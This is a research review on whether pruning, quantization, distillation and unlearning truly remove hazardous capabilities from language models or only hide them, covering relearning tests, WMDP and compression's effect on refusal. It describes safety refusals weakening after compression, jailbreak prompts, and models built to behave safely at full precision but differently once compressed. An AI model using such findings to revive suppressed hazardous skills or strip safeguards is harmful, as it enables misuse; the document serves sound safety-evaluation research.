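# Does Compressing or Pruning a Neural Network Remove Dangerous Capabilities or Only Hide Them?

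## What it means to remove a capability and what it means to hide one

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller, faster or cheaper to run by removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely. Developers use it to fit large language models, the systems behind chatbots, onto phones and modest servers. Some models can help with tasks their developers don't want them to assist, such as breaking into computers or handling dangerous pathogens. If a model stops showing such an ability after compression, the ability may be gone, or it may remain in the network, where ordinary questions don't reveal it but a little extra training could restore it. The same uncertainty applies to unlearning, a group of methods designed to remove a chosen ability.

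A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs one number. The numbers passed between layers are called hidden states. The final layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next word. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the correct next word tends to score well. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller dataset, with smaller adjustments. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, put the usual step size at a tenth to a thousandth of the one in pretraining.

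Here, a capability is anything a model can do under some realistic prompt or after modest further training. A model's default behaviour shows only some of its capabilities. For example, a model that has learned to decline a question it could answer still has the capability to answer it, although its default behaviour has changed.

### Four ways to alter a trained network

Pruning deletes weights. In its simplest form, it computes W′ = W ⊙ S, where W is a layer's table of weights, S is a table of the same shape that contains only zeros and ones, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. This sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Methods differ in how they place the zeros. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) discusses Wanda alongside magnitude pruning. Wanda multiplies the size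 of each weight by the size of its inputs and removes the weights with the lowest products, so a small weight can survive if its inputs are large. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, which makes the network easier to speed up on ordinary hardware.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual reduction as going from 16- or 32-bit numbers to 8, 4 or even 2 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so weights that differed slightly often become identical.

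Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that the first network, the teacher, assigns to all possible answers. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), this often works better than training the student from scratch on the original task. If the student starts from random weights, everything it gets from the teacher comes through the teacher's outputs.

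Unlearning trains a model further on two sets of examples, a forget set of what it should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. Some methods lower the probability of the forget-set text, others scramble the hidden states that such text produces, and others teach the model to decline to answer. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort these methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They add that many of the methods meant for removal may work as suppression in practice, so the designers' intention is not a reliable sign of whether the knowledge is gone.

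### Absent, blocked or disconnected

Suppose a model answered a set of questions before it was compressed or pruned and fails them afterwards. The information may be absent from the weights, so the model would have to be taught it again. It may be present but blocked, meaning that the network still works out the answer but a later step overrides it, as a trained refusal does. Or it may be present but disconnected, because the path that used to turn it into words no longer uses it. Someone typing questions sees the same failure in each case.

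A similar distinction in psychology dates back to at least 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much faster a person relearns a list they can no longer recite. He took the time saved as a sign of what the person had retained. The relearning test applies the same idea to a neural network by fine-tuning a treated model and recording how fast the lost ability returns.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, produced an unusually clean case of disconnection. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, until it could recall every fact about both. For each attribute, such as home town, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed well before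 the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though no facts about group A had appeared in training again, before slowly declining.

This happens because all questions about home towns have much the same form, so an update that teaches one new person's home town also shifts the hidden states for everybody else's. Early in fine-tuning, these shifts all point toward B's half of the answers. For each old fact a, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's answer scores into c + vₐ, where c is the average change over all of group A's facts of that type and vₐ is the remainder for that fact. When they subtracted c, the collapse disappeared entirely. The facts had kept their positions relative to one another, but the whole set had shifted so that the final layer could no longer read it correctly. The slow decline came from vₐ and remained after c was subtracted,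 so that part was real loss. Evidently, a single network can be losing some information while it still holds other information that is only disconnected from its output.

The result was much the same in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Deleting one direction of change from each weight table restored most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden, while deleting a random direction of the same size restored none.

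Unlearning can leave a network in a similar condition. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took models that had been through several unlearning methods and attached a small trainable decoder to each layer's hidden states. They trained the decoder on part of the forget set and tested it on held-out questions, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. When asked for the year of a celebrity stag party, a treated model answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

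Their theorem shows why this is possible. Let ε measure how strongly the final layer reacts when the hidden state moves in the direction that carries the sensitive fact. Under the theorem's assumptions, the information that leaks into the output is at most proportional to ε², but the minimum amount left in the hidden state does not depend on ε. Training based only on outputs can therefore drive the leakage to zero by making the final layer insensitive to that direction, while leaving everything before that layer intact.

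Clever prompting will not reliably expose a disconnected fact either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a test on Yi-6B, a model with about six billion weights, after a simple form of unlearning. Fine-tuning restored the lost knowledge, but paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prefix (text meant to get round a model's safeguards), worked examples in the prompt, and quantization did not. A failed jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

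### The wrapper experiments

Jain and colleagues gave an early demonstration of hiding in 2023, using models small enough to analyze in detail. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to count letters in a string, including the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's instead, on data in which the b's usually or always outnumbered the a's by exactly one. This allowed the network to use a shortcut, counting the a's and adding one, and it tended to do so when pretraining had included very little counting of b's.

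Judged by its outputs, such a network seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. But when the researchers pruned 5 to 15 carefully chosen neurons, the old skill returned and the new one got worse. They called the thin layer of change a wrapper. A simple linear readout from the middle of the network could also recover the number of a's, so the network was still doing the original computation.

They then retrained the network on its old task. Where the old and new skills overlapped strongly, performance recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. In the shortcut case, recovery took about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison network that had learned only to count b's. The wrapper account fits fine-tuning with small step sizes best, since larger ones changed some of the underlying computation.

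A further experiment used models that wrote short children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. The researchers fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists and trained a control model on stories without twists. They then taught both kinds of model to write twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a classifier, for the control and for one of the models that had been fine-tuned to leave twists out.

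| Training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to leave out twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models start with the same score. After 30 steps the treated model is ahead, and by 3,000 steps the control has caught up. The individual figures may be imprecise, because almost every percentage Jain and colleagues report for this test is a multiple of one-sixteenth, rounded, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. But the pattern repeats across their other treated models, most of which began with more twists than the control.

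A network can regain a lost skill even when it is retrained on something else. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes small networks in which erased concepts left traces and returned during fine-tuning on unrelated concepts. It offers two possible explanations. The erasure may have changed the weights so little that almost any small further change can undo it, or the erased concept may share features with neighbouring concepts, so that training on those rebuilds it.

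### A never-trained model as the yardstick

The story experiment needed its control because the first row alone could not show whether 56% after thirty steps was revival or quick learning. Removal, then, is a change after which regaining a capability takes about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Hiding, or suppression, is a change after which the capability no longer shows but returns with far less training than that. The comparison model, which researchers often call an oracle, has the same design and the same training, minus the unwanted material.

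Privacy research has a stricter standard. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve "machine unlearning" for cases with an exact list of training examples to delete. The treated model must then be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. Dangerous capabilities rarely come with such a list, because a model can learn virology from millions of scattered sentences. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) therefore define the forget set as examples that show the capability, whether or not they appeared in training.

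Low scores cannot establish removal under either standard, because a model can score low whether the knowledge is absent, blocked or disconnected. Zero is also the wrong target. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the material may still give partly correct answers from general knowledge, and that a model that refuses every question can score lower than the retrained one. An unusually low score may therefore be a sign of suppression.

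Even a perfect match with the oracle's outputs doesn't show that a capability has been removed. Lee and colleagues pretrained a small language model on English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs were nearly identical, so that no test of outputs on that text would have shown that it had learned Korean. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) raises a related problem. Researchers commonly score treated models by how closely they match an oracle on the trained questions, and leftover knowledge can raise that score.

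Relearning speed is the better test, though its results do not carry over from one dataset to another. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with oracles retrained from scratch. Every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the oracle did on handwritten digits, but more than the oracle did on photographs of faces.

Some definitions of removal allow for some recovery through fine-tuning. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. That standard is defensible for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, because outsiders can't change its weights. It is of little use for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also defines its terms by the attacker's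 access. Behavioural suppression holds against people who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting would have to hold against people who have the weights.

### Measuring how much comes back

The recovery fraction expresses a relearning result as a single number:

R = (score after recovery − score after treatment) / (original score − score after treatment)

An R of 0 means that none of the lost performance returned, and an R of 1 means that all of it did. In an invented example, a model scores 65% on a four-choice test, falls to 28% after treatment (guessing would give 25%), and climbs to 58% after brief fine-tuning. Then R = (58 − 28) / (65 − 28) = 30/37, or 81%. A never-trained model given the same fine-tuning reaches only 35%. If that model had also started from 28%, new learning would account for 7 of the 30 points regained, so most of the recovery was not new learning.

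R is easy to misread without the last comparison, because any model can reach a high R with enough training, even one that has truly lost the capability. R therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of fine-tuning. It is also unstable when the treatment barely lowered the score, because the denominator is then small. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the Knowledge Recovery Score, to measure how much knowledge returns when researchers restore individual internal parts of the original model.

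The fine-tuning data matters too. If it contains the test answers, a higher score shows only that the model can memorise. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by retraining on half of the old task's data and testing on items outside that half. Performance on the old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining from that point restored it to nearly 100%, and retraining from the end of the new training restored it to 96%. The model could not have relearned the test items from different ones, so it must have retained them.

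### The benchmarks that recur

Most experiments on unlearning use one or more of three public tests. One is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. The paper reports 4,157 questions in one version and 3,668 in the conference proceedings. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a high score does not prove the model unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

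*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors to represent private people who appear in only a few documents. GPT-4 generated 200 of these authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and the task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers know exactly where the model got its information, and they can compare a model made to forget some authors with one that never saw them.

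*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulates requests to remove copyrighted or private text from a model, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It judges the result on six criteria, including whether the model still repeats passages word for word and whether it still answers questions about them. It too includes a retrained model for comparison.

TOFU and MUSE thus provide the comparison that a claim of removal needs, a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. But their content is harmless, and forgetting an invented novelist may not resemble losing a skill. WMDP is much closer to the real concern, but it has no defined set of training documents and therefore no such model to compare against. Anyone who claims removal on WMDP has to find or build one.

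## What ordinary compression does to a model's abilities

People who compress a model to save memory or money accept some loss of quality, but they aren't trying to remove any particular ability. Whether a dangerous ability survives depends on which parts of the model the method deletes or rounds.

### How the methods choose

Magnitude pruning scores a weight w as |w|, and Wanda scores it as |w|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's inputs while the model processes some sample text. SparseGPT, another common method, uses w²/[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where H is a table of how the layer's inputs vary together on the sample text and j is the weight's position. This score estimates how much the layer's output would change if the weight were set to zero and its neighbours were adjusted to compensate. SparseGPT deletes the lowest-scoring weights and makes those adjustments.

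Depth pruning deletes whole layers, often choosing them by their Block Influence score, 1 − cos(h, h′). Here h and h′ are the hidden states entering and leaving a layer, and cos(h, h′) is 1 when they point in the same direction. Layers that barely change the hidden state's direction score near zero and are deleted first.

None of these scores depends on what a weight is for, so a weight that helps the model recall a property of a virus is scored the same way as one that helps it recall the length of a river.

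Part of what a pruned model loses depends on the sample text used during pruning. By default, Wanda and SparseGPT use ordinary web pages. When Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, pruned Llama-3.1-8B using maths and science questions instead, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 36.9% to 55%. The same change brought no significant improvement for quantized models. Web pages seldom contain laboratory protocols, so pruning with them could in principle damage hazardous skills more than average, but that would be an accidental effect of the sample.

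### Facts outlast reasoning

Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The table shows the percentage of the original score that two of the models they tested kept. AWQ and GPTQ are popular ways of rounding weights to 4 bits. Both pruning methods removed half the weights.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen-2.5-7B, reasoning |
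|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 84 | 40 | 90 | 79 |
| SparseGPT | 86 | 48 | 93 | 76 |
| AWQ | 100 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 99 | 99 |

In these experiments, quantization removes almost no factual knowledge, and pruning harms reasoning far more than knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that developers have in effect tuned their compression methods on multiple-choice knowledge tests, and so preserved the knowledge those tests measure.

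The knowledge column overstates how much the pruned models retained, because it averages ratios of raw accuracy without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general four-choice exam that forms part of the score, pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so Llama kept only about 43% of its lead over chance. Qwen kept about 90% of its lead after the same pruning.

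Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one, so a compressed model may recognise a fact among four options but be unable to produce it itself. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that on *LLM-KICK*, an earlier benchmark, some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual question answering while still predicting ordinary text reasonably well.

### Cutting out layers, then retraining

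In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tracked six abilities as they removed layers from four openly available chat models and then repaired the models, which had 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost 2 of their 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28, or between 12.5 and 25% of each model's layers. The researchers chose the size of each cut so that the damage was large but still measurable. The results therefore show the order in which abilities break within a model, but give little evidence of which model best withstands losing layers.

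Two abilities, school maths and function calling, collapsed in all four models, where scores fell to at most 7% of their original values. Function calling means writing a correctly formed command for an external program, and much of the failure was in the form of the commands. After the cut, Llama produced a readable command for 6% of the prompts and Qwen for none. Removing just 4 of Qwen's layers had already wiped out both abilities.

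Beyond those two, the order is less certain. Agreement between the four models' rankings, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 but fell to 0.62 when Dhoka and colleagues adjusted for guessing. Before compression, Llama and OLMo scored only 32% and 36% on the four-choice knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose.

The repair was a fine-tuning run on answers written by the unpruned model. The short version used a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the long version used 4.48 million, spread evenly over six sets of prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of the original score after pruning, after the short repair and after the long repair.

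| Model | Function calling | Instruction following | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 → 88 → 90 | 43 → 67 → 70 | 7 → 38 → 58 | 76 → 115 → 115 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 54 → 62 | 20 → 58 → 59 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 57 → 67 → 67 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5 → 93 → 77 | 33 → 70 → 77 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 87 → 96 → 94 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4 → 97 → 98 | 66 → 71 → 73 | 2 → 21 → 37 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

Immediately after pruning, function calling appeared as thoroughly lost as maths. In three of the models, it then recovered almost completely within a million tokens of further training, while maths recovered slowly and was still improving at the end of the long training run. The scores measured straight after pruning did not predict this difference.

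It is harder to tell how much of the recovery was revival and how much was new learning, because the experiment has no never-trained model for comparison. Models like these read trillions of tokens in pretraining, so a million tokens is very little to learn a skill from. But Dhoka and colleagues took their practice material from tasks similar to the tests (the maths prompts came from the training half of the same benchmark), so the models may have learned the style of the questions.

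A smaller result in the same study is better evidence of hiding. A linear correction to the hidden states, which required no training, restored part of these models' function-calling ability. The correction can't have taught them anything about commands, so the remaining layers must still have held some of the skill, which the cut had disconnected.

A short relearning test can make an ability look lost when it is only slow to return. Dhoka and colleagues fitted recovery curves to trial runs of at most 300,000 tokens to predict where more training would help. For SmolLM2, the fitted curve had maths levelling off after regaining 4% of its original score, but the long repair took it to 34%. Recovery also depends on which weights are retrained. When the researchers trained only Qwen's last three layers, its weakest ability ended at 6% of the original score, compared with 21% when they trained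 small add-on weights in every layer.

### How much comes back after other kinds of pruning

He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared repairs after structured and unstructured pruning of one model, LLaMA2-7B, in *PASER*. Their method picks fine-tuning examples from the areas where the pruned model's predictions have drifted furthest from the original's. The unpruned model averaged 62.9% on seven common-sense tests. The last column gives the recovery fraction defined earlier, calculated from their averages.

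| Pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner (structured, 25%) | 57.8% | 61.1% | 65% |
| SliceGPT (structured, 25%) | 54.3% | 64.3% | 116% |
| Wanda (2 of every 4 weights) | 54.4% | 62.0% | 90% |
| SparseGPT (unstructured, 50%) | 59.9% | 62.8% | 96% |

A recovery fraction of 116% means the model gained more than it had lost. Some of that gain is probably new learning, since the unpruned model never received the same fine-tuning, and the same may be true of the other rows. The two structured methods are at opposite ends of the range, so the figures don't show that structured pruning does more permanent damage. Heavier cuts left more lasting damage in some models. After LLM-Pruner removed half of LLaMA2-13B, the model regained about 55% of what it had lost, while the much larger LLaMA2-70B regained about 80%. He and colleagues attribute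 the difference to the larger network's spare capacity.

When they tried to repair the LLM-Pruner model by fine-tuning it on all of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, its average fell from 57.8% to 35.6%. Fine-tuning the same pruned model on a larger dataset brought its average back up to 62.7%. Someone who had tried only Alpaca might have concluded that the lost abilities could not be recovered.

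Maths and programming recovered less well in Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They took models already specialised for one of the two skills and scored each neuron by

S = (average activity on the skill − average activity on other tasks) / standard deviation,

then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, trying to shrink the model while sparing the skill. Accuracy fell gently up to about 15 or 20% of the neurons and steeply after that. At 35%, the maths model with 7 billion weights had dropped from 94.5% to 57.9%, and fine-tuning on about 7,500 problems brought it to 73.8%. The programming model of the same size went from 85.4% to 43.3% and back up to 68.3%. Those are recovery fractions of 44% and 59%, well below most of He and colleagues' results, and they fit the slow return of maths in the depth-pruned models.

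Some of the damage was a failure to stop writing. After 30% of its neurons were removed, the larger maths model fell into repetitive loops in 99.7% of its answers, often after giving the right result. Fine-tuning cut the rate of looping to 22.8%.

Siam and colleagues also did the reverse, deleting the 10% of neurons most specific to the skill. Accuracy on that skill fell to zero, while question answering and dialogue held up fairly well. They report no fine-tuning afterwards, so the deletion may have removed the skill or only disconnected it. The choice of neurons clearly matters, since the larger maths model still solved more than half its problems after losing the 35% of neurons least specific to maths.

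### Refusal can change separately

Weakening a model's refusals gives users access to abilities that the refusals were blocking, without adding new ones. A compressed model can therefore be less capable than the original but more likely to help with harmful requests.

In 2024, Hasan and colleagues pruned three chat models with Wanda and tested them on 225 harmful tasks wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Removing up to about 20% of the weights made some of the models harder to jailbreak, and models that were safer to begin with benefited more. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite effect from magnitude pruning, which made refusal unstable at 10% and 20%. The paper's explanation is that safety training sits in small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. This explanation needs more support, because a weight that changes only slightly during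 fine-tuning can still be large.

Depth pruning weakened refusal in all four of Dhoka and colleagues' models. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and didn't judge whether the other replies were harmful or garbled. Repair could raise or lower refusal rates. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After a repair that included no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

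Garbled replies can also make a model look safer than it is. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found fewer harmful answers after pruning with Wanda removed half the weights, but mostly because more of the output was incoherent. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one quantized build of Gemma-7B gave invalid replies to 99.8% of harmful prompts and produced no safe or unsafe answers. Two 4-bit builds of the same model worked normally and gave safe answers at rates within one percentage point of the original's 92.9%.

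*SafeStart* (2026) cites work that also finds quantization close to neutral for most models. However, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found large exceptions among 45 quantized builds of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In ten builds, text quality held up while the refusal rate fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose.

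In the quantized models that Kadadekar probed, the hidden-state direction that carries refusal was still nearly identical to the original's, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every case. So the internal signal can survive while the behaviour fails, and this seems to happen as easily with safety training as with any other skill.

A plausible objection is that any disturbance of this size would have upset refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and found two shifts in opposite directions. When the researcher started the reply with a few compliant words, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. On jailbreak prompts without those opening words, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%, though it also refused more harmless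 requests that resembled jailbreaks.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random or shuffled errors of the same size, and the effects averaged out near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of each shift. The outcome therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which helps explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar had found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often in two other 4-bit formats, on different prompts. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but differently once compressed.

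Bias also changes unevenly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reviews earlier work in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found bias in 6 to 21% of previously unbiased test items after quantization to 3 bits.

How much general performance a compressed model keeps is a poor guide to how much safety it keeps. Across 17 pairings of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the two (−0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Wanda left Llama-3.1-8B's safety score unchanged and cut Qwen-2.5-7B's by 23%, although Qwen had kept more of its reasoning ability. Yet Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that a compressed model usually inherits the full-size model's safety evaluation and rarely gets its own.

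### Hazardous knowledge before and after

The simplest test would be to score a model on WMDP, compress it, and score it again, but published results of that kind are scarce. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives 16-bit scores on the biology questions for two models that have not undergone unlearning, 76.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 80.3% for Qwen3-8B. It gives 4-bit scores only for models that have undergone unlearning, so its results don't show how compression alone affects the scores. *AQUA-LLM* (2025) examines quantization and accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which are related to hazardous knowledge but don't specifically measure it.

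General knowledge scores are a rough substitute for hazardous knowledge scores, since none of the usual compression methods targets hazardous facts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% on MMLU at full precision, and von Rad and colleagues' two 4-bit versions scored 61.2% and 61.4%. Rounding to 4 bits should therefore hardly change its WMDP score, unless facts about pathogens are unusually easy to lose. Heavy pruning would probably lower the WMDP score, by a lot in Llama and by much less in Qwen, and would also make the model worse at harmless biology.

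Even if compression left a model's WMDP score unchanged, the score would not measure all of the danger. Compression harms planning and calculation more than multiple-choice knowledge, so a pruned model might keep the facts but lose some of its ability to combine them. That would make it less useful to an attacker for a while, but Dhoka and colleagues' models regained part of their maths ability after a short fine-tuning run, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model in the same way.

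## Pruning the neurons that serve a concept or skill

Compression usually aims to preserve a model's abilities, but the same tools can delete the neurons that serve a particular skill, as Siam and colleagues did with maths and programming. This would remove a dangerous skill if that skill had its own neurons. If it shares neurons with harmless skills, the deletion would leave some of it behind or damage the harmless skills.

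### Scoring neurons against two kinds of text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming from general-purpose language models. Most neurons output a value close to zero most of the time, so they measured a neuron's importance to a dataset by the average size of its output on that data. They then scored each neuron n:

Score(n) = Importance(forget set, n) / (Importance(retain set, n) + ε)

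Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that is active on code and mostly inactive on other text gets a high score. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores on the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times. Recalculating helped slightly, since other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that reduced next-token prediction accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Lighter pruning, which reduced accuracy on general text by 5%, reduced accuracy on code by only about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. That is discouraging for removing knowledge of hazardous biology, which probably resembles ordinary biology more than code resembles prose.

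How well the skills separated also depended on the model. Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, with pruning in the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the losses on code and general text was 59.6 percentage points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. OPT's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, while Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by encouraging redundancy, but they now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised.

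Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining would restore the lost skill, because retraining large models is expensive. They suggested that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. This has some merit. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which come to suppress an answer during unlearning while the knowledge behind it stays intact. Pruning can't create such neurons, because it only deletes. But it can still leave knowledge in the model, disconnected from the output. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their pruned models lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

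They do compare pruning with retraining in one experiment, on images. After they pruned a classifier to forget rockets, its accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while its accuracy on everything else went from 89.8% to 89.4%. A classifier retrained without rockets scored zero on rockets and 90.1% on everything else. These scores are close, but they compare only outputs, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual model showed that a model can retain much of what it was meant to forget even when its outputs match those of a model that never learned it.

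A later paper, *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), also describes the effect of pruning-based unlearning on a model's overall capabilities as unknown. In one encouraging result from a much smaller cut, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B to stop it writing toxic comments, and the model's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%.

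### A concept that returned in two epochs

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did retrain their pruned models. They started with small language models fine-tuned to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or something else. To locate the concept of a place name, they compared each neuron's average output on place names with its average output on words from other categories. They ranked the neurons by the size of the difference and deleted the top half.

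In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, this nearly destroyed the labelling skill. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and wrong labels, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining (two passes through the training data), a recovery fraction of 98%, and to 0.928 after eight.

Lo and colleagues then checked which layers the concept had moved to. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining it held 9%, and the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, a similarly small model, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it. In the larger GPT-2, the concept ended up spread more evenly across its layers.

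Part of this shift comes from how it was measured. The researchers counted a neuron as strongly responsive if it ranked high among all the neurons, so deleting the top neurons in the last layer raises the rank of neurons elsewhere, even if none of them has changed. Some neurons clearly had changed, though. One DistilBERT neuron took on place names without losing its earlier associations. The words that activated it most strongly originally included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs they included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" had returned alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

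Lo and colleagues cautiously suggest that such neurons were primed to take over because they already responded to related words. Their results for people's names give another reason for caution. In that test, the last layer ended up responding most strongly to the pruned concept, but the words that excited its neurons before and after had almost nothing in common on average (a similarity of 0.04, where 1 would mean the same meaning).

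### Was it recovery or fresh learning?

DistilBERT's quick recovery doesn't establish that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining used the same labelled news text as the original fine-tuning, and it took two epochs, only one fewer than the original had taken to teach the entire task. The experiment needed a comparison with a DistilBERT that had never learned to label names, with the same neurons deleted and the same two epochs of training. If that model also reached about 0.915, the pruned model's recovery would be no evidence that it had kept anything from its earlier fine-tuning.

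The pruning also wasn't selective. The F1 scores above cover every kind of name, so the model could label almost nothing after its "location" neurons were deleted. DistilBERT wasn't tested with random neurons deleted, so it may have failed just because half its neurons were missing.

Lo and colleagues did run that test in DistilGPT2 by deleting the same number of neurons at random. The table gives the F1 scores for all names.

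| Neurons deleted | Before | Pruned | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tied to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.453 |

Deleting random neurons did over four times as much damage as deleting concept neurons. The randomly pruned model gained more over the first two epochs, 0.111 against 0.069 for the targeted model, but took longer to recover. A simpler explanation for the difference in recovery time is that the targeted model had little to recover, though Lo and colleagues take it as confirmation that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons.

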